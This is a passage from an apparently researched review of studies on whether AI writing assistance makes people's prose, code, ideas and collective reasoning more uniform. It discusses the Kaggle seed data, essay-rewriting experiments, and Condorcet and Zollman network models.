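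Their measure of success, F1, combines how many members of a group a program finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. A perfect score is 1. F1 fell by an average of about 0.06. The programs were never very accurate, so this drop is better judged as a share of their advantage over random guessing. The last column of the table gives that share, calculated from Sourati and colleagues' scores.

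| Trait | Random guessing | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

By this measure, rewriting removed between a third and a half of the usable signal for most traits, and nearly all of it for age. The errors were also skewed. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the programs more often classified authors as older, male and less empathetic, and more often classified them as Democrats, even when they were Republicans. A reader who relied on the same cues would therefore learn less about the authors and form a false impression of some of them.

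However, the programs had learned only from unedited writing, so part of the drop may have occurred because the rewritten text was new to them. A program trained on rewritten texts might find other cues that still work. Members of Congress also don't write like most people, so the figures for age, gender and party may not apply to ordinary emails.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment avoids the first problem because they trained separate programs on assisted and unassisted writing. A program correctly identified an essay's author as Indian or American 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. Accuracy fell much further, from 82.9 to 60 per cent, for emails asking a manager for two weeks' leave, a task that gave writers no reason to name a dish or a festival. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55 per cent. The sample of emails was small,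 but the drop suggests that AI assistance changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

With AI assistance, the Indian participants' essays moved towards the Americans' unassisted style more than the Americans' essays moved towards the Indians', although both shifts were small. The variety of words in the Indian essays also rose to the American level, which made the Indian writers' vocabulary richer by that measure but removed a difference between the two groups.

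Some of the lost material was content. One participant without AI described Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, through the worship of the goddess Lakshmi and of cows, and the lighting of earthen lamps. Another, who accepted AI suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled out the piece with family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". An essay on biryani written without AI explained that the writer cooked it in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and served it with date chutney, while an assisted essay praised its "rich flavors and spices". These examples were selected, and different people wrote them, so they illustrate the change but don't measure it. They do suggest that a change in style is hard to separate from a loss of content, because a stock phrase takes the place of a detail that a reader from elsewhere might have learned from.

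Dialect could disappear in the same way without broad statistics showing it. Fitterer and colleagues point out that the overall variety of words can rise even as regional words are lost, and they recommend tracking those words individually.

Readers also use style to judge how much effort went into a text. A carefully written job application used to show that the applicant had spent time on it, but a model can now produce one in seconds. Sourati and colleagues worry that employers will favour applicants whose assisted prose fits expectations over those who write distinctively but with less polish. Polish was never a fair test of effort, since educated and fluent writers could achieve it more easily, so losing it as a signal isn't wholly bad. Some readers can also tell when a model did the writing, so one employer may think an applicant lazy where another, reading the same application, sees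 diligence. Trott describes a study in which people who often used models for writing identified AI-generated articles with 92.7 per cent accuracy, while people with little experience of models managed 56.7 per cent, not much better than guessing.

The writer may also lose something. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in the Axios article that people do some of their thinking as they write, so they miss some of that thinking when they hand over the writing. This is her opinion rather than a measured effect, and it applies less to people who have already written a full draft themselves.

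Confidence is harder to separate from meaning. "I have a feeling these figures are off" and "The figures appear to contain inaccuracies" describe roughly the same problem, but only the first makes clear that it's one person's hunch. If a model turns the first into the second, a colleague may act as though someone had checked the figures. A comparison of embeddings could easily rate the two sentences as equivalent. Sourati and colleagues counted words but didn't test whether tentative claims stayed tentative.

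The most serious worry concerns mental health. Researchers use patterns in language to help detect depression and suicidal thoughts, and Sourati and colleagues warn that a more uniform style could hide those patterns. They did not test this on patients. Their third study checked whether known links between types of words and personal traits remained after rewriting. People high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, used more negative emotion words, and rewriting left that correlation almost unchanged (0.190 before and 0.199 after). But the difference between men and women in their use of these words shrank by almost two-thirds.

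Some of the links that the team counts as lost had hardly weakened. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which took it below the usual threshold for statistical significance but would make no difference to anyone reading a single message. The greater difficulty for a clinician may be that only some cues survive, and that it is rarely clear from a patient's message whether a model has edited it.

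## Does sameness of wording bring sameness of ideas?

If only style is converging, people who use AI should still have different ideas even as their wording grows more alike. This is difficult to test in prose, where changing the phrasing often changes the point. It is easier to test in computer code, where two programmers can use the same variable names but solve a problem by different methods, or the reverse.

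### Same code, different methods

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the program that makes the best predictions from a dataset. Everyone in a contest works on the same task, so a change of topic can't explain why their programs become more alike. Burtch collected 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests from 2019 to mid-2026, removed the programmers' comments and measured each program in two ways.

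The first measure, TF-IDF, captures syntax, the literal wording of the code. It counts terms and pairs of neighbouring terms, and gives more weight to those that few programs contain. The second is an embedding model trained to place programs close together when they do similar jobs, so it captures the approach. To check that the two measures capture different things, Burtch wrote 25 test programs by combining five methods with five naming schemes, and measured the distance between programs as one minus the cosine similarity. Programs with the same method but different names were 0.75 apart in syntax and only 0.03 in approach. Programs with the same names but different methods were 0.10 apart in syntax and 0.27 in approach.

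Burtch then fitted the same kind of before-and-after model that Sourati and colleagues used for prose. Before ChatGPT's launch, the average distance between submissions to a contest was steady in both syntax and approach. Afterwards the distance in syntax, which started at about 0.78, shrank by about 0.0017 a month, or roughly 0.07 in total by mid-2026. The distance in approach shrank by 0.0007 a month, too little to distinguish from no change.

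That null result is less decisive than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for approach runs from a fall of 0.0021 a month to a rise of 0.0006, so approach could have converged as fast as syntax did without the test detecting it. Burtch's other outcome, effective rank, is more convincing. It counts the independent directions in which a contest's submissions vary, using the same formula as the effective number of ideas but applied to shares of variance. For syntax, it started at about 33 and fell by 0.16 a month against its earlier trend. For approach, it started at about 25 and, if anything, rose. Even the pessimistic end of that interval is a loss of less than one direction out of 25. Repeating the analysis with a different embedding model also showed no convergence in approach.

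The detailed results support this. Variable names, library names and the routines for loading and plotting data converged, but calls to machine-learning algorithms, where competitors make the main decisions, did not. Competitors who had published code before ChatGPT existed also converged in syntax but not in approach, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain the result.

One finding does count against the cosmetic view. Burtch trained a program to recognize comments written by a model and used it to estimate how much AI each contest's competitors had used. Where the share of AI-assisted submissions was ten percentage points higher, the average distance was 0.017 lower in syntax and 0.009 lower in approach. The difference in approach is statistically significant even after adjusting for similarity in syntax. However, this is only a correlation between contests, and the effective rank for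 approach showed no significant link with AI use. The finding is also compatible with the flat trend. The share of submissions with AI-written comments rose from about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent over the period. If the link were causal, that rise would have reduced the distance in approach by about 0.014, which is far too little to show up in the trend analysis.

### The choices people leave to the model

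Burtch argues that people converge on the choices they leave to the model. A programmer may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but not how to load the data. Programmers' algorithms then stay as varied as before, while their data-loading code converges on the model's defaults.

His clearest example is the random seed. Machine-learning programs use chance to split data and set starting values, and a seed is a number that fixes the outcome so that others can reproduce it. Most programmers regard the choice as arbitrary. Many picked 42 even before AI assistants, because it is the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42 per cent of the submissions that set a seed used 42. By May 2026 the figure was 91.9 per cent. Burtch masked the seeds before measuring similarity, so this change did not contribute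 to the fall in syntactic variety.

A shared seed is usually harmless for any one programmer. But Burtch cites research showing that the seed can affect how well some models train, so a default that nobody thinks about could skew many results in the same direction. He also found that when Kaggle re-scored entries on hidden data, scores tended to drop more in contests with more uniform submissions. Most of the variation in uniformity comes from differences between the contests' tasks, though, so AI may have little to do with those drops.

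Kaggle also encourages variety, because competitors win by doing something the others haven't and quickly learn whether it worked. Burtch expects more convergence in routine programming, where someone who wants a bug fixed may not care how. He did not see the competitors' prompts, so he infers that they kept control of the algorithm from the fact that algorithms stayed varied, which is close to assuming the answer. Experiments in which researchers decide what the AI supplies give a better test.

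### When the model supplies ideas

In the best-known of these experiments, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers AI-generated ideas for a short story. According to the summary in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the ideas led raters to judge individual stories more creative but made different writers' stories more alike. The experiment compared embeddings of whole stories, so its measure of similarity reflects both ideas and wording, though embeddings mostly capture what a text is about.

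Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had already studied argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. They measured vocabulary and content separately. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), writing with InstructGPT reduced the variety of both vocabulary and content and made different authors' essays more similar.

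Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) gives a broader estimate, combining 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with and without AI. The studies measured variety of meaning with embeddings or expert ratings. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334, which means that AI-assisted work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then about 59 per cent of the time a randomly chosen assisted piece would be more similar to other assisted pieces than a randomly chosen unassisted piece would be to other unassisted ones. The figure would be 50 per cent if AI made no difference.

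The effect is small, but there would be none if the convergence were only cosmetic. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that publication bias (the tendency of journals to prefer positive results) did not explain it. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that ideas converged most when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and less on open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This may be because people solving a practical problem can settle for the first sensible proposal, while the paperclip exercise rewards a long list of unusual answers.

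Ideas can become less varied even when a person leads the conversation with the model. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote down their own idea and then refined it with a model. The researchers compared each idea, before and after refinement, with the centre of everyone's initial ideas. Ideas became less varied both when the model led and when the person led but the model offered suggestions. The analysis was exploratory, but it measured ideas people had formed before seeing any AI output, so the model must have moved them away from their starting points.

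*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares product ideas from people with ideas generated entirely by models. The models' ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth for customers' willingness to buy the product, but they were also more alike in meaning. As the models generated more ideas, those ideas covered steadily more of the range of human ideas, with no sign of levelling off at 1,000, though some kinds of human idea stayed hard to reach. A company that generates 1,000 ideas therefore loses less variety than 1,000 people who each ask for one idea and use it.

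### When the model edits finished work

Many people use AI only to improve a draft, which should be the use least likely to affect their ideas. Two studies from March 2026 tested this on students' essays.

Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays, on car-free cities or the US Electoral College, three times with a different prompt each time. The prompts were to simply improve the essay, to strengthen its argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and to rewrite it "in your own way". GPT-5 then scored every version on several features, and the team measured how much the scores varied from one essay to the next.

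| Feature of the essay | "Improve this" | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connection between parts | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Departure from standard structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

The figures show the change in variance from the students' originals. The essays became almost equally coherent, which a teacher would probably welcome. When the model simply improved them, the least coherent third rose from an average of 2.1 out of 5 to 4.1, and the most coherent third from 3.5 to 4.1.

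The rise in the last row is weaker evidence than it appears that ideas survived. The score reflects how many viewpoints an essay contains and how well it combines them, not which viewpoints they are. The variance could therefore rise even as the class had fewer ideas between them, for example if some essays presented a single view and the others all presented the same three. The study measures structure, which lies somewhere between style and content, and doesn't show whether the students' conclusions grew more alike.

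*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring conclusions. The team, from Google DeepMind and several universities, used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. The team gave the original drafts and the feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

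The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in the embedding space, in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits or only for corrections to grammar. Style accounts for some of that movement. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives, which makes any essay sound less like one person talking. But some edits also changed the argument. One student had written that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that America wasn't ready because "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is a reason to think that it is ready.

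This is a selected example, and a shift in embeddings can't measure how often such reversals happen. But Sourati and colleagues' checks for gist could have missed this kind of change.

The same team also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The team randomly chose 55 of them to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Twenty-eight used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people who worked without it. The other 27 had it write much of the text. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9 per cent higher among these heavy users than among the people without AI, which is a difference in argument rather than style. The heavy users' essays also clustered tightly in the embedding space. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were as satisfied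 with them as the other participants were with theirs.

Some of the rise in neutral essays may reflect who chose to rely on the model, since people with no firm opinion about money might have written neutral essays anyway. Random assignment avoids this self-selection problem only when all 55 people with access are compared with the 45 without. Half of the 55 wrote much as they would have alone, so the effect of having access must be smaller than the headline figure.

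Professionals delegate judgements too. A reviewer who has a model write a whole review also delegates the judgement of what makes a paper good. Abdulhai and colleagues studied papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that had one review by a person and another that a detection program attributed to a model. The human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, while the reviews attributed to models were 136 per cent more likely to mention whether others could reproduce the work.

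### Does delegation reconcile the results?

If Burtch is right, people should converge on ideas when the model supplies the ideas, and on wording when it supplies only the wording. Dong and Yakura tested nearly this in the human half of their metaphor experiment, which they had registered in advance. One group wrote metaphors and short explanations without AI, a second received AI suggestions for both, and a third came up with their own metaphors and received AI help only with the explanations. The table shows how much closer the average text in each AI group was to the centre of its pool, in cosine similarity, than texts written without AI were to theirs.

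| What the AI helped with | Metaphors alone | Metaphors with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor and explanation | +0.036 | +0.028 |
| Explanation only | +0.007 (not significant) | +0.046 |

When people chose the metaphors themselves, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before. Convergence appeared only when the comparison included the AI-polished explanations. Burtch found the same pattern in code, but this experiment controlled who chose what. The experiment is the best evidence that the cosmetic view is right about some uses of AI and wrong about others.

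Li and colleagues varied the division of labour more finely. Each story passed through a chain of stages, from planning to writing to two rounds of review and revision. In all-human chains, different people handled the stages, while in all-AI chains GPT-4 Turbo handled them all. The researchers scored variety as one minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt. The human stories scored 0.53 and the AI stories 0.19. Two AI chains that had no contact with each other both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

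In other chains, people took over just one kind of task. The final stories scored 0.36 when people wrote the plan and 0.28 when they wrote the draft from an AI's plan. The first drafts were about equally varied in both cases, but the AI's revisions then removed more of the variety from the stories with an AI plan. People who only reviewed the AI's work barely raised the score (0.21), while people who made the revisions themselves raised it to 0.40, because they threw out or changed parts of the plot.

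So whoever makes the plan has a lasting influence on the story, as delegation predicts. But a human plan closed only about half of the gap between the AI chains and the human ones. A plan leaves many smaller choices to the model, such as a character's job or the last scene. Style may also explain part of the remaining gap, since the scores come from embeddings of whole stories.

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 first-year students were asked how a university could get its alumni to notice and use its merchandise shop. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. Access to ChatGPT raised the students' marks by 0.86 on a five-point scale, from an average of about 2.1, and increased the number of ideas in each answer. The main ideas of students with ChatGPT differed from one another about as much as those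 of students without it, which seems at first to contradict the account. A short course in causal reasoning made the ideas more varied, with or without ChatGPT.

Burtch takes this to mean that ChatGPT polished the students' solutions without changing their ideas, but the trial doesn't fully support that. About half of the gain in marks remained after the researchers accounted for the coherence, style and number of ideas in the answers, and the answers also moved closer to what three experts had recommended. ChatGPT therefore seems to have changed the substance too. Perhaps beginners with a narrow brief think of much the same things anyway, which would leave little variety to lose. The estimate is also rough, because the researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, and only three classes had ChatGPT without the reasoning course. They could have missed a modest narrowing of the size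 de Rooij and Biskjaer found.

Other results fit the account less well. The student who asked for corrected grammar didn't mean to delegate the conclusion, but the model changed it. The choices the model actually makes are what matter, and a person who doesn't check the result closely may not know what they were. People can also absorb a model's ideas without delegating any choices. Dolan reports that in a few of the studies in the meta-analysis, people's ideas remained more alike on new tasks after they had stopped using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare this to fixation, a well-known effect in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. The evidence is preliminary, but if it holds up, delegation can't be the whole explanation, because those people were choosing for themselves.

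### Where ideas should narrow most

With those exceptions, delegation explains most of the evidence better than a general claim that AI does or doesn't make people think alike. If this explanation is right, ideas should narrow most when someone describes a goal and leaves the method open, when many good methods exist but the model strongly favours one, and when nothing rewards being different. A small business that asks for "a marketing plan", or a student who asks for a thesis as well as an essay, meets all of these conditions. Li and colleagues point to "vibe coding", in which a person asks for a program without a detailed plan and the AI produces both the plan and the code. The person then no longer makes the choice that stayed varied on Kaggle. Beginners are more exposed than experts because they are less likely to know that there is a choice to make.

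Sameness also depends on how many people delegate. Suppose everyone who chooses independently picks something different, and everyone who delegates gets the same answer. Two people then match only if both delegated, so the share of matching pairs is the square of the share who delegate. If 17 per cent of people delegate, about 3 per cent of pairs match. If 50 per cent delegate, 25 per cent of pairs match, and if 90 per cent delegate, 81 per cent do. In practice, independent choices sometimes match and delegated ones sometimes differ, but the same reasoning explains why early data can look reassuring and why an experiment on one person at a time misses the problem. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) similarly argues that what a person gains from AI help depends partly on how many others use the same model. Under neutral prompts, every model it tested produced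 ideas that were more alike than those of unaided people.

People also have a reason to delegate more to AI. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, independent raters gave higher marks for creativity to writers who had taken their ideas from the AI. For most writers, taking ideas from the AI also reduced the pool's variety, but when non-native English speakers worked with it in their own language, both the ratings and the variety improved. Writers who thought up their own metaphors kept the pool varied but didn't get the higher ratings. In Asirvatham and colleagues' trial, graders gave lower marks to answers that were unlike everyone else's, so students who wanted a good grade had a reason to let ChatGPT choose their ideas.

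## Do groups reason worse when their members read and write alike?

People who let a model choose their ideas tend to end up with similar ones, but this harms a group only if the group needed the variety. Long before chatbots, mathematicians, economists and philosophers worked out several situations in which groups do need it. Their theories are about variety in evidence, methods and beliefs, not prose.

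### Many voters, one source

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and nobody's mistakes depend on anyone else's. The majority is right whenever at least 51 people are, so its chance of being right is the sum, over every *k* from 51 to 101, of

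C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*)

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101. The total is about 98 per cent. If each person had only a 40 per cent chance, the same arithmetic would make the majority wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that on half the questions everyone consults one source and repeats its answer, and that the source is also right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is then right about 79 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60). Each person is as accurate as before, but on half the questions their mistakes no longer cancel out.

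A group of people who always repeat the source does more damage than its size suggests:

| People out of 101 who always repeat the source | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 50 | 60% |

With 50 followers, the source's answer wins if just one of the other 51 people agrees with it, so the group is no more reliable than one person.

These figures assume that the source is no better than the voters. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, each person who copied it would be right far more often than by voting independently, but a group of 101 copiers would still do worse than 101 independent voters. Eleven independent voters reach the right answer only about 75 per cent of the time, so they would do better by copying the source. A good shared source helps people who decide alone or in small groups, and harms a large group only if it is less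 reliable than the group's pooled judgement. Members of real crowds are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and went to the same schools. The same arithmetic applies to panels of AI judges.

Condorcet's result depends on people making independent mistakes, and their prose doesn't reliably show whether they do. People who check a fact separately are independent even if they report it in identical words, but people who ask a chatbot and write up its answer in their own words are not. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of films before writing about the best movie of all time. Software that detects AI text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote it. A reader who finds the same film in ten such articles may count one opinion as ten. Writers who all relied on Google's top results could create the same illusion, but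 AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

### Different ways to search

Many problems require a group to search for a solution rather than vote on one. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a team picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers could beat a team of the best ones. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, by diversity they meant differences in how people represent and try to solve a problem, rather than in race, gender or age.

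The problem solvers in the simulation were programs looking for the highest of 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random height. Each program has three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. It checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13, and stops when none of the three steps reaches a higher point. There are 6,840 such programs. A team of ten chosen at random found higher points than a team of the ten that did best alone.

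Thompson (2014) reproduced this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* and listed the programs from one run. The ten best programs used only ten different step lengths between them, and six of those programs included a step of 10. One random team used 19 of the 20 possible lengths. A team gets stuck only when none of its steps leads upwards, so the random team had more ways to keep climbing.

Thompson, a mathematician, attributes the result to randomness rather than diversity. Hong and Page had scored diversity by comparing the programs' lists position by position, and when Thompson built teams with the highest possible score, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But this score treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. So her test may show that the score is a bad measure of useful diversity, not that diversity is useless.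 Hong and Page also assigned heights at random. When neighbouring points have similar heights instead, as in many practical problems, teams of the best performers do better unless the pool of search methods is larger.

Thompson's criticism of the theorem that accompanies the simulation is harder to answer. She shows that the theorem is false as stated, because ties between points can break it, and she considers the corrected version trivial. The corrected version assumes that no program always succeeds alone, that wherever one program gets stuck another can find a better point, that one program is best on average, and that extra copies of a program add nothing. If there are six programs, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, and together they always reach the top. Keeping the best fifty of 10,000 draws gives fifty copies of the best program, which sometimes fails. The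 six programs together therefore beat the copies of the best one, but the assumptions already guaranteed that result. The theorem doesn't support Page's advice on how to choose 200 employees from thousands of applicants.

A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but values her point about randomization. Neither side disputes that extra copies add nothing in the theorem. Thompson objects that people aren't copies, since ten people probably wouldn't all paint the same wall of a house, as ten copies of one program would. That objection is somewhat weaker when all ten people get their method from one chatbot, although a model's repeated answers aren't exact copies either.

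Hong and Page's argument is about methods, so it gives no reason to expect worse results on Kaggle, where competitors' variable names converged but their algorithms stayed varied.

### Agreeing too early

A group can also go wrong by settling a question before it has enough evidence. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this with a model. In one version, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50 per cent of the time and a new one that they know works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time. The new drug is in fact the better one, but the doctors don't know that. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then uses Bayes' rule to update that belief based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Doctors who give up on the new drug produce no more evidence about it, so if they all give up, the group never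 discovers its mistake.

Bad luck can easily cause this. Suppose a doctor who is 52 per cent confident in the new drug sees it work for 484 patients out of 1,000. Even if the new drug is better, a result at least that bad happens about 15 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in the drug's favour by (0.501/0.499)^(2 × 484 − 1,000), which is 0.88, and the doctor's confidence drops to 48.8 per cent, low enough to switch back to the old drug. If every doctor sees these figures, those who only slightly favoured the new drug all switch together. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, most never see the bad batch and continue testing the new drug. Zollman found that well-connected groups agreed faster but were more likely to agree on the worse option.

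*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with success rates up to 70 per cent and groups of up to 100. Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. If the new drug worked 60 per cent of the time, a trial of 1,000 patients would almost never make it look worse than the old one, and withholding results would only slow everyone down.

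Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that extreme beliefs can keep an option alive just as limited communication can, because a few bad results don't change the scientists' minds. But when scientists had both extreme beliefs and limited information, the group never agreed. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to many kinds of teams, which can benefit from keeping several solutions for a while before they settle on one.

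A chatbot that gave every doctor the same summary of the evidence would work like a fully connected network. On a hard question, it could lead them all to drop a good treatment at once. Having some doctors keep testing the unpopular treatment guards against this, whether or not they all report their results in the same template.

### From prose to thought

Sourati and colleagues try to connect prose to these theories in their article on expression and thought. They argue that narrow model output affects the people who adopt it and, through them, the groups they form. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

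Researchers studying models' viewpoints gave GPT-3.5 questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on morality 1,000 times, at a temperature of 1. Its answers varied much less than those of people around the world, and were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies. GPT-3.5 is old, though, and its answers varied less partly because the researchers were comparing one model with many people.

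In one experiment, people wrote about social media with the help of a model that researchers had set up to favor or oppose it. Both their texts and their answers to a later survey leaned toward the model's view. This shows that a model set up to favor one view can influence its users' opinions. It doesn't show that ordinary assistants favor one view on most subjects, although heavy users of GPT-4o mini did write more neutral essays about money and happiness.

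The evidence on reasoning is more indirect. People do reason differently. Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by shared habitat or dependence on one another, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Relying on one style of reasoning can also hurt performance. When GPT-4o classified vehicles under a simple rule with a few exceptions, it took four times as long to learn the right labels if it reasoned step by step, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions. But this result doesn't show whether people copy a model's reasoning. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has followed people's reasoning over the long term.

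Sourati and colleagues rely mainly on Hong and Page to extend their argument from individuals to groups, but Hong and Page's result holds only under the conditions described above. They also cite studies in which people who recalled events together reinforced the details they shared and forgot the ones nobody mentioned. They expect models to have the same effect on millions of people at once, which is plausible but still a prediction.

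Style plays a small part in this argument. The participants in the social media experiment adopted a position, which they could have expressed in any style. People who adopt only a model's vocabulary keep their own evidence and methods, which are what the group theories depend on.

### How varied are the claims in models' answers?

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that uniform output isn't a problem in itself, but becomes one when a few models are the main way people get information. Viewpoints the models leave out are then harder to find, and the subjects the models emphasize can shape political debate. To assess that risk, researchers need to measure how much the claims in the models' answers vary, whatever the style.

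In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did this for 27 models and 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall, and historical figures and events from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million answers. A model split these into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other, so that two sentences making the same point in different words count once. They then calculated the effective number of claims for each topic, with the formula used for the effective number of ideas, and adjusted for how completely each sample covered the claims a model might have made.

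In every model family except Qwen, newer versions made more varied claims than older ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity within models had not fallen. Both findings can be true, because two essays on democracy can have nearly the same embedding and still contain different facts.

Even so, every model's answers were less varied than ordinary web pages. The study compared them with up to 40 Google results per topic, found by searching for the topic's name. The web pages contained an average of 3,110 effective claims, while GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. The true difference is at least 18.7 per cent, and probably larger, because the adjustment for coverage could only understate it.

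The figures describe what many users see collectively, so one person may learn more from a single GPT-5 answer than from a single web page. The count includes false claims, so a model that invented a different date for each battle would score well. Counting false claims may partly explain why small models scored higher than large ones, though Wright and colleagues suspect that large models repeat themselves because they memorize more. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the gap could now be smaller or larger.

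Giving a model web pages to draw on (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) raised the effective number of claims from an average of about 940 to nearly 1,600. The gain varied by country and was among the largest for the United States, probably because the team had searched Google from there. Wright and colleagues also compared answers about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English version significantly more for five countries and the local version significantly more for none. A student in one of these countries who asks in English may get a fluent answer that omits what local historians consider important.

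In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, however, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models questions with many valid answers in two subject areas and found that the models often repeated a few standard ones. So models can include more claims in their essays than they used to and still give most people the same first answer.

### Can knowledge collapse?

A model's omissions do limited harm if people can still find the missing claims elsewhere. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks when people would bother to look. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and worth finding.

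In his simulation, a bell-shaped curve with long tails stands for everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare or eccentric knowledge in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The 100 most recent samples form the public's picture of the truth. People profit when their sample brings that picture closer to the real curve, so neglected knowledge becomes more valuable. They learn from earlier rounds which source is more profitable.

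Peterson measures the gap between the public picture, *q*, and the truth, *p*, with the Hellinger distance:

H(*p*, *q*) = (1/√2) × √∫(√*p* − √*q*)² d*x*

The distance is 0 when the curves match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. With no discount on AI, it was 0.09 after nine generations. A 20 per cent discount raised it to 0.22, about 2.3 times as far from the truth by Peterson's calculation, and a 50 per cent discount raised it to 0.40.

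The size of this effect depends heavily on how much the AI is assumed to leave out. In the default version, it omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40 per cent of the curve. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, which omits only about 5 per cent, the effect was minimal. Wright and colleagues' figures aren't on the same scale, but GPT-5's modest gap behind web search gives little support to a cut-off as severe as the default.

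The other assumption is that every ten rounds a new generation takes what the public currently knows to be all there is to know. AI then samples from the middle of a distribution that has already narrowed. Without this turnover, the public still lost the rare knowledge that AI left out, but the loss didn't grow over time. People also prevented much of the damage when they quickly learned which source was more valuable.

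It is reasonable to worry that people won't know what is missing from AI-generated text. Peterson asked two small models, Phi-2 and Llama 2 13B, for lists of twenty languages, 100 times each. Italian, which has about 68 million speakers, appeared 508 times. Sign languages, which about 72 million people use, appeared once. A reader who saw only these lists would have no reason to suspect that sign languages were underrepresented.

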